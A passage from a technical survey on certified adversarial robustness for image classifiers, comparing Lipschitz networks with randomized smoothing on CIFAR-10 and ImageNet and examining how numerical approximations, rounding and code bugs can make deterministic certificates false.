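For CIFAR-10, n · d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. If the law held exactly, a model would need at least that many parameters to fit the data this closely with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The smaller LipNeXt model has fewer and the larger one has more. But the number is only a rough guide, because the law leaves out constant factors and depends on the scale of the inputs and on noisy labels.

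However, size does not currently seem to limit these networks. The law is about fitting the training set, and Prach and Lampert's networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly. The difficulty is achieving wide margins on new images as well.

How much data would be enough? Prach and Lampert prove that if a classifier exists that is robust to l∞ changes of size δ, then simply copying the label of the nearest training image gives 99% robust accuracy at δ/2, provided the training set has at least

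37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

examples, where the brackets round 1/δ up to a whole number. With δ = 0.1 and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, that is 37 followed by 3,072 zeros. It is a sufficient number and not a necessary one, and real images are far more regular than the theorem assumes. Still, separation by itself makes a robust classifier possible without making it learnable from 50,000 photographs.

Another experiment by Prach and Lampert shows why CIFAR-10 is hard to learn robustly. The 16 directions in which its images vary most account for about 72% of the total variance. Using only these, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 97% certified accuracy on the training images, but even an ordinary network classified only about 43% of the test images correctly. These strong features are thus easy to fit robustly but generalize poorly. Prach and Lampert then combined the 16 directions with the weak ones beyond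 the 512th and removed everything in between. An ordinary network still reached 86% test accuracy, while robust test accuracy was only 35%. A robust classifier therefore seems to need the directions of intermediate variance.

Adversarial training has the same difficulty, so certificates are not its cause. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood an l∞ attack on 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. Yang and colleagues also added dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random units during training, to a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. Accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 84.7%. At least some of the apparent trade-off was therefore due to overfitting.

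### Loose certificates or vulnerable networks?

Better proofs could recover some of the lost accuracy without changing the network. To see how much, we can combine certified accuracy with accuracy under attack, which sorts the test images into four groups: those the network gets wrong without any attack, those where an attack changes its answer, those with a certificate, and those left undecided because both the attack and the proof failed.

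The next table does this at radius 36/255 for CIFAR-10 networks from earlier sections. The first two rows are the eight-layer networks from Fazlyab and colleagues' 2023 comparison, the third is Trockman and Kolter's Cayley network, and the rest come from Béthune and colleagues' experiment with different Lipschitz limits.

| Network | Wrong without attack | Broken by attack | Undecided | Certified |
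|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.5% | 55.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| GloRo | 23.0% | 7.8% | 10.8% | 58.4% |
| Cayley | 24.7% | 10.2% | 6.0% | 59.2% |
| Lipschitz limit 1 | 49.0% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 43.3% |
| Lipschitz limit 4 | 37.9% | 5.3% | 13.9% | 42.9% |
| Lipschitz limit 8 | 37.2% | 10.3% | 21.7% | 30.8% |

A perfect certificate could move only the undecided images into the last column. This would add at most six points for the Cayley network, which would still fail on more than a third of the test set. In every row except the first, errors on unmodified images outnumber undecided images. The undecided share may be too high in some rows, since only the Cayley figures use AutoAttack and a stronger attack might break more images.

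Higher limits leave more images undecided. In Chiron and colleagues' network with a limit of 128, at least 32% of the test set is undecided. Tighter certificates are much more useful when a designer chooses a high limit to get high clean accuracy.

The table counts only the direct effect of loose certificates. They can also do harm during training, because the network has to become flat enough for the bound to certify an image, even if its prediction there was already stable. Chiron and colleagues' results give a rough indication of the size of this effect. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 0.5. The Lipschitz network that did best under the same attack had 76.9% and 53.0%, about ten and nine points lower. The networks differ in more than the certificate, and an attack can only overstate true robustness, but gaps this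 wide suggest that requiring a certificate lowers accuracy more than training for robustness alone does.

Even without certificates, robustness takes a lot of data and computation. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but this was measured against l∞ attacks, so it isn't comparable with the l2 figures above. That network trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to the scaling law from the same work, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many.

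## How do deterministic certificates compare with randomized smoothing?

Randomized smoothing achieves the highest certified accuracies at large l2 radii and works with any base classifier, with no constraint on the network's layers. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common prediction. However, certifying an image usually takes thousands of passes through the network, and each certificate has a small chance of being false.

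### The radius from a vote

Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier puts the noisy input in class A, the most likely class, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that A remains the most likely class under every change to the input shorter than

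R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. The noise added to a CIFAR-10 image is much larger, with a typical length of 0.5 · √3072, or about 28.

No larger radius can be certified from the two probabilities alone. For any longer change, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has the same probabilities at x but whose smoothed prediction differs after the change. With two classes, this worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the change. A real network may be robust to much larger changes.

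The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

### Smoothing as a Lipschitz construction

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. If p(x) is the smoothed probability of one class, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier.

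To see why, let h be 1 when the base classifier returns the class and 0 otherwise, and let z be the component of the noise in some direction, divided by σ. By Stein's lemma, the slope of p in that direction is the average of z · h, divided by σ. For a given p, this average is largest when h is 1 exactly where z exceeds −Φ⁻¹(p), and it then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the product of the two slopes is at most 1/σ.

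The difference between two such scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ. Brau and colleagues point out that dividing the score gap by 2/σ gives exactly Cohen's radius. The factor is 2 rather than the margin certificate's √2 because the bound applies to each score separately.

### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure guesses the top class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then draws 100,000 new copies and counts how many the network assigns to that class. From this count it computes a lower bound p on p_A that holds with probability at least 99.9%. It uses 1 − p as the upper bound on p_B, so the radius becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

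The number of samples limits the radius that randomized smoothing can certify. If all n samples receive the same label and the allowed failure probability is α, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 the maximum is 0.95, even for a base classifier that gives every input the same label.

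A Lipschitz network needs only one pass to certify an image, whereas randomized smoothing took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using a 2018 graphics card. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet. At the same speed, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would have taken 64 days.

Predictions without a certificate take less computation. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Cohen and colleagues also note that an attacker can make the classifier abstain by moving the input near the edge of the certified radius, where class A's share of the vote may be barely above one half. The certificate still holds for the ideal smoothed classifier, but the user gets no answer. A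 Lipschitz network returns the certified class everywhere within the radius.

Randomized smoothing always has some chance of issuing a false certificate, but that chance can be made tiny. With 100,000 samples, reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the maximum radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ, and three times as many samples restore the original radius. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet changed little with α, the allowed chance of failure. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, but they overstate how many more samples are needed to lower it.

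### Denoising the image first

If smoothing requires a classifier trained on noisy images, an existing classifier can't be used unchanged. Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, avoids retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser in front of it. The certificate stays valid because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove noise of many strengths, so the method selects the step whose noise level matches σ and denoises the image once. Denoising in many small steps, as in image generation, made the classifier less accurate. Carlini and colleagues suspect each extra step destroys information about the original image.

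Without retraining, this approach reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, up from 57.0% for the best earlier methods. At radius 3, it reached only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best method in the same table. The classifiers also had the advantage of extra data. The CIFAR-10 classifier had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection, and Carlini and colleagues mark their ImageNet results as using extra data too.

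Extra data can account for a large gain at small radii. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 73% to 80% by pre-training alone, but certified accuracy at radius 1 stayed at 38%.

More recently, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise. The classifier therefore sees images unlike those it trained on, and the difference grows with σ. To correct for this, they search for noise that maximizes the loss after denoising and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best certified accuracy so far against l2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so smoothing can probably now achieve higher certified accuracy than Carlini and colleagues reported.

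### Certified accuracy at matching radii

On CIFAR-10, papers on smoothing usually report certified accuracy at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, while papers on Lipschitz networks report it at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The table pairs classifiers with similar clean accuracy. MACER (2020) trains the smoothed classifier to have a large certified radius. All accuracies are in per cent.

| Classifier | Extra data | Clean | 36/255 (0.141) | 0.25 | 72/255 (0.282) | 108/255 (0.424) | 0.5 |
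|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | None | 81.5 | 71.2 | – | 59.2 | 45.9 | – |
| Smoothing, MACER | None | 81.0 | – | 71.0 | – | – | 59.0 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | – | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| Smoothing, diffusion denoiser and fine-tuned classifier | ImageNet-21k | 91.2 | – | 79.3 | – | – | 65.5 |

Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so the smaller LipNeXt certifies at most 45.9% at radius 0.5, at least 13 points less than MACER. The larger LipNeXt certifies at most 55.8%, about ten points less than the denoised classifier. AOL Large certifies 49.0% at radius 108/255, also well below MACER.

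The two approaches may be close at 36/255. MACER's certified accuracy there must lie between 71.0% and 81.0%, compared with 71.2% for the smaller LipNeXt. In the second pair, smoothing's certified accuracy lies between 79.3% and 91.2%, compared with 81.7% for LipNeXt. The second pair also uses different kinds of extra data. The generated images come from a model trained only on CIFAR-10, while ImageNet-21k contains millions of new photographs.

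ImageNet allows a direct comparison at radius 1:

| Classifier | Extra data | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | None | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, Cohen and colleagues | None | 57% | 37% |
| Best earlier smoothing result listed by Carlini and colleagues | None | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | Yes | 77.1% | 54.3% |

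A smoothed network from 2019 with about 25 million parameters therefore scores almost 15 points higher than a Lipschitz network from 2026 with two billion. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations use 1,000 images or fewer. This is true of the ImageNet results, though Cohen's and Carlini's groups both used the full CIFAR-10 test set. But sampling error is too small to explain the gap, since the margin of error is about four points for a random sample of 500 images and about three for 1,000.

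These results also bear on whether certificates have to reduce clean accuracy so much. Multiplying Φ⁻¹(p(x)) by σ gives a 1-Lipschitz score, so every smoothed classifier defines a 1-Lipschitz score for each class. Some of these classifiers are far more accurate on ImageNet than any Lipschitz network so far. Lipschitz networks must therefore have low accuracy largely because such functions are hard to build and train from bounded layers, not because of the Lipschitz condition itself. Smoothing avoids that difficulty by averaging an unconstrained network over noise, but nobody can compute the average exactly.

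### Smoothing without randomness

With suitable noise, the average can be computed exactly. Levine and Feizi did this in 2021, but their certificate uses the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. Their noise places random thresholds along the scale of each pixel value, and the base classifier receives only the thresholds that the value lies between. A change of size t to one value crosses a threshold with probability proportional to t. The probability that any value crosses a threshold is at most the sum of these probabilities, so the bound depends on the l1 distance.

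That sum is a valid limit even if the thresholds for different values depend on one another. The method can therefore use a short list of fixed noise patterns and run the network on all of them. Gaussian smoothing cannot do this because its l2 guarantee relies on independent noise in every direction, and a grid over 3,072 dimensions would be far too large to enumerate.

An l1 certificate implies only a weak l2 certificate. A change spread evenly over all the values of a CIFAR-10 image has an l1 size √3072, or about 55, times its l2 size. Singla and colleagues calculate that Levine and Feizi's l1 radius of 4 guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.072, about half of 36/255.

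The same conversion applies to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which makes certification nearly ten times faster by passing the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. Its 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at an l1 radius of 0.5, which guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.009.

### Smoothing a Lipschitz network

Another way to reduce the sampling burden is to smooth a base network whose Lipschitz constant L is already known. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) derives a bound for this combination. Consider a score between 0 and 1, and pair each noise vector with its mirror image across the plane perpendicular to the direction in which the input moves. The scores for the two noisy inputs differ by at most 1, because of their range, and by at most L times the distance between them.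 Using the smaller limit for each pair and averaging over the noise gives a Lipschitz constant of at most

L · erf(1 / (2√2 · L · σ)),

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of the normal distribution. This is never worse than L, the bound for the base network, or 1/(σ√(2π)), the bound from smoothing alone. For L = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, each of those is about 0.80, while the combined bound is 0.63. For the same margin between the smoothed scores, the certified radius is then about a quarter larger.

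A small Lipschitz constant L also makes the scores vary less under noise, with a variance of at most L²σ², so fewer samples are needed for a given precision. The certificate is still probabilistic, and the gain over smoothing alone is small when L is large, as it is for ordinary networks.

### The case for each approach

Cohen and colleagues favour smoothing because it makes no assumptions about the base classifier and works with networks of any size. It reduces the problem of resisting attacks to classifying well under noise, which ordinary training handles much better. Carlini and colleagues add that a user can combine an existing denoiser and classifier in fewer than 15 lines of code, so better models improve the certificates without new theory.

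Brau and colleagues favour Lipschitz networks because the guarantee is certain and takes one forward pass, which matters for systems that must respond quickly, such as vehicles. Carlini and colleagues' randomized smoothing pipeline for CIFAR-10 processed 825 noisy images per second on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, certifying one image with 100,000 samples takes about two minutes, and certifying the full test set takes two weeks.

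Smoothing needs far fewer samples if the user wants only a fixed, small radius. At σ = 0.25 and a failure chance of 0.1%, 21 unanimous votes are enough to certify a radius of 36/255, and 301 are enough for a radius of 0.5. These counts exclude the separate votes used to pick the class, and an image needs more if its votes disagree. Even the easiest image takes dozens of passes through the network, but the extra computation may be worthwhile on ImageNet, where smoothing certifies many images that no current Lipschitz network can.

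## Can a deterministic certificate be wrong?

A deterministic certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it makes an error. The proof behind the margin certificate covers every alteration shorter than M / (√2 · L), so the method has no built-in chance of issuing a false certificate, whereas randomized smoothing has a small one. But the proof concerns real numbers and assumes that L is a true upper bound. A program has to calculate L, compute the scores in limited precision and compare them, and an error at any of these steps can make the radius too large. If the program underestimates L, the certificate may be false, while an overestimate only makes the certificate understate the network's robustness.

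### Approaching the norm from below

Several methods use power iteration to estimate spectral norms, but its estimates approach the norm from below, so they can make the certified radius too large. For the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and the starting vector (1, 0), the first estimate is 1, while the true norm is 1.618. With a margin of 0.5, a program that stopped there would report a radius of 0.354, but the true norm gives only 0.219. The second estimate makes the radius just 2.3% too large, but the same error in each of 20 layers would make it 59% too large.

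A bad starting vector can make a wrong estimate of the norm appear to have converged. For diag(3, 1), whose norm is 3, the starting vector (0, 1) gives an estimate of 1 at every iteration. A random starting vector almost never matches this case exactly, but it can come close, and the estimates may then seem to settle long before they reach the norm.

CPL layers magnify the error because they divide by the square of the estimated norm. If the estimate is 2.3% too low, a layer with all its ReLUs active multiplies the most stretched direction by −1.094 instead of −1.

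Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the norm from above. Their starting point is the Frobenius norm, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values and so is never smaller than the largest one. Gram iteration replaces the matrix G with GᵀG, which squares every singular value, and repeats. After t − 1 replacements, taking the Frobenius norm and then the appropriate root gives

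(σ₁^(2^t) + σ₂^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t).

As the exponent grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum. The result is an upper bound at every step, so stopping early costs some certified radius but never invalidates the certificate. For the matrix above, the two methods give:

| Step | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 1.7321 |
| 2 | 1.5811 | 1.6266 |
| 3 | 1.6172 | 1.6181 |
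| True norm | 1.6180 | 1.6180 |

With n singular values, the bound after t steps is at most n^(1/2^t) times the true value. For 128 singular values and 12 steps, it is at most 0.12% too large. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 iterations, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. The program also has to rescale the matrix at each step to prevent overflow, and it must undo this rescaling at the end for the result to be an upper bound.

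For convolutions, the method applies Gram iteration to the small matrix at each frequency and takes the largest result, which assumes circular padding. Suppose a layer takes a row of three pixels and subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour. Its norm is 1.73 with circular padding but 1.80 with zero padding, so using 1.73 for a zero-padded network would inflate the certified radius by 4%. A follow-up paper, *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024), covers both types of padding.

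### Stopping a series or a search early

An SOC layer is only approximately orthogonal because it cuts off the exponential series. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* bounds the resulting error. For a skew-symmetric matrix A, the sum of the first k terms differs from exp(A) by at most

‖A‖ᵏ / k!,

which shrinks very quickly as k grows. Since exp(A) has norm 1, the norm of the truncated layer is at most 1 plus this error. Singla and colleagues put the error at 2.42 × 10⁻⁶ per layer, which gives a 40-layer network a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.0001.

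That figure matches the formula for 12 terms and a norm of 1.8. For a norm of 2.1, the limit for 3 by 3 kernels, the formula gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per layer and 1.0006 for the network. In both cases the error changes the certified radius by less than 0.1%.

Singla and Feizi (2022) use 15 terms at test time. They also measure the Lipschitz constant of each SOC layer with the power method, multiply the results and divide the certificate by the product. Because they use the power method, the correction may be slightly too small. Dividing by the theoretical bound would be safer and would barely reduce the certificate, because with 15 terms and a norm of 2.1, the error is at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ per layer, about the size of a single rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

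The theoretical bound requires a guaranteed limit on ‖A‖, and the original SOC method enforces its limit using norms from power iteration. In *Orthogonium*, a paper on their software library of that name, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) instead use AOL's rescaling, which guarantees the limit without iteration. They report that the series then needs three or four iterations instead of six.

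CRC-Lip, the certificate for a small curved network on top of the convolutions, has a similar weakness. Its radius depends on the minimum of a function, which a numerical search can only approach from above, so the computed radius is too large. Singla and Feizi accept a solution if the gradient there is at most 10⁻⁶ and count the radius as zero otherwise. The remaining excess should be tiny, but the test does not prove a limit on it.

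### Rounding

Even when the formulas are exact, a computer stores most numbers approximately. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, while bfloat16, the format LipNeXt uses for training, keeps between two and three. The matrix for a 30° rotation has entries of size 0.8660 and 0.5. bfloat16 rounds 0.8660 to 0.8672, so the stored matrix stretches every vector by a factor of 1.001. A 32-block LipNeXt applies 64 matrices in turn, and 64 stretches of this size would compound to about 7%.

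It is unclear how large the effect is in LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch, so their shortened exponential should leave almost no error in the finished weights. Training software also often keeps a more precise copy of the weights. But the paper does not report how close the final matrices are to orthogonal. Brau and colleagues raise the same concern, that the constant now depends on the arithmetic of the whole training pipeline.

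Anyone with the weights could check this with little computation. If the norm of XᵀX − I, computed in high precision, is at most e, then X stretches no vector by more than √(1 + e). Multiplying these factors over all the matrices gives a value of L to divide by.

Rounding also affects the scores. Suppose it changes each score by at most η at every input. The computed margin can then exceed the true one by 2η at the original image, and the program can lose another 2η at the altered image. The safe radius is therefore

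(M − 4η) / (√2 · L).

With M = 0.5, L = 1 and η = 0.01, the radius drops from 0.354 to 0.325. An error of that size is plausible in bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.016 apart. In 32-bit arithmetic, η is normally far smaller, but it is hard to prove an upper bound on it for a deep network.

### Mistakes in published code

The largest known errors come from ordinary programming mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the reference code for GloRo and found three ways to obtain false certificates:

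- **Small weights.** During power iteration, the code added a small constant to a vector's length to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights were small, this constant swamped the true length and the estimated norm came out too low.
- **Tied scores.** When looking for the closest rival, the code skipped every class that tied with the top one. If all the scores were equal, it certified the answer at any radius, even though the input was exactly on the decision boundary.
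- **Rounding to zero.** For extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz constant was 0, and the code then certified every input at every radius.

To demonstrate the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and shifted scale from one layer to the next, which left its predictions and its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The code computed a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

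This matters most to someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on the standard code to check it. Published GloRo results need not be far off. On networks trained in the usual way, the GloRo code reported certified accuracy at most 0.22 percentage points higher than a certifier with a verified implementation did, and part of that difference may come from the verified certifier's slightly looser bounds.

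Other code has contained errors too, including the implementation mistake behind the original SLL accuracies. Boissin and colleagues report that the original Householder activation lacked a factor of 1/√2, which gave it a Lipschitz constant of √2. Both matrices in the formula that Singla and colleagues published are orthogonal, so any error must be in the code. It probably did not affect the published results. An extra √2 at each of the dozens of activations in a 40-layer network would have inflated the certified radii many thousandfold, so nearly every correct answer would have had a certificate at 36/255. The published network had 73.24% clean accuracy but only 58.12% certified accuracy at that radius.

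Boissin and colleagues found the problem by using automated tests that compute the singular values of each layer. Such tests catch large errors but can miss small ones, because they allow tolerances of 0.0001 to 0.005 for the library's convolutions. If forty layers each had a Lipschitz constant of 1.005, their combined constant could be as high as 1.22.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

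Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a specification. Under their specification, the program may certify an answer at radius ε only if the network gives the same answer for every input within ε of the original. The program first computes a Lipschitz bound for the difference between each pair of class scores, then compares these bounds with the score gaps for each image.

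Every approximation in the program errs on the safe side. It uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers and computes norms by Gram iteration. To keep the fractions short, it cuts them to 16 decimal places at each step and adds a proven bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots by repeatedly replacing a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. Starting from 2, the guesses for √2 are 1.5 and then about 1.4167, and they never fall below the true value.

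The proof takes a few standard mathematical facts as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It also models the network in real arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. The certifier rules out rounding errors in its own calculation of the radius, but the scores it receives may still contain them.

The table shows its results on a 2021 laptop. "Unverified" is the certified accuracy that the GloRo code gives for the same network.

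| Dataset | Radius | Clean | Certified | Unverified | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

The long computation happens once per network, and certifying each answer then takes about 8 milliseconds. Verification itself barely lowers certified accuracy, but the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. That restriction explains the low CIFAR-10 figure, which is less than half of what the best convolution-based and shift-based networks reach at the same radius with unverified code. Tobler and colleagues think it may be possible to extend the certifier to convolutions.

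### What a correct certificate leaves out

An answer can be wrong even when its certificate is valid. In the same experiments, the verified program certified 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but only 35.95% were both certified and correctly classified, so about 22% of the certified answers were wrong. The share was about 5% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.4% on MNIST.

The l2 distance is also a poor measure of how noticeable a change is to people, for brightness changes as well as sideways shifts. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by five levels out of 255 is barely visible, but it moves the image by 1.09, more than two and a half times the largest standard radius. Multiplying every pixel value by 0.98 darkens the image only slightly, but it moves an image with an average pixel value of 0.5 by at least 0.55.

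A Lipschitz network can cover some of these changes if someone lists them in advance. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, one can certify each of the 25 shifted images. Brightness varies continuously, but a certified radius of 0.354 covers changes of up to 1.6 levels in either direction. Seven copies of the image at evenly spaced brightness levels would therefore cover every change of up to ten levels, provided the network gives all seven the same answer with at least that radius. This approach becomes impractical when many kinds of change can occur together, such as shifts combined with rotation, shadows and blur.

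A radius also means little unless its units are clear. If a program divides pixel values by a standard deviation before certifying, it must multiply the radius by the same number to express it in the original pixel units. When each colour has its own standard deviation, the safe conversion uses the smallest. Resizing an image also changes distances. Halving its height and width by averaging blocks of four pixels shrinks distances by at least half, so a radius of 1 on the small image guarantees a radius of 2 on the original. Enlarging it by copying each pixel into a block of four doubles distances, so a radius of 1 on the large image guarantees only 0.5 on the original.
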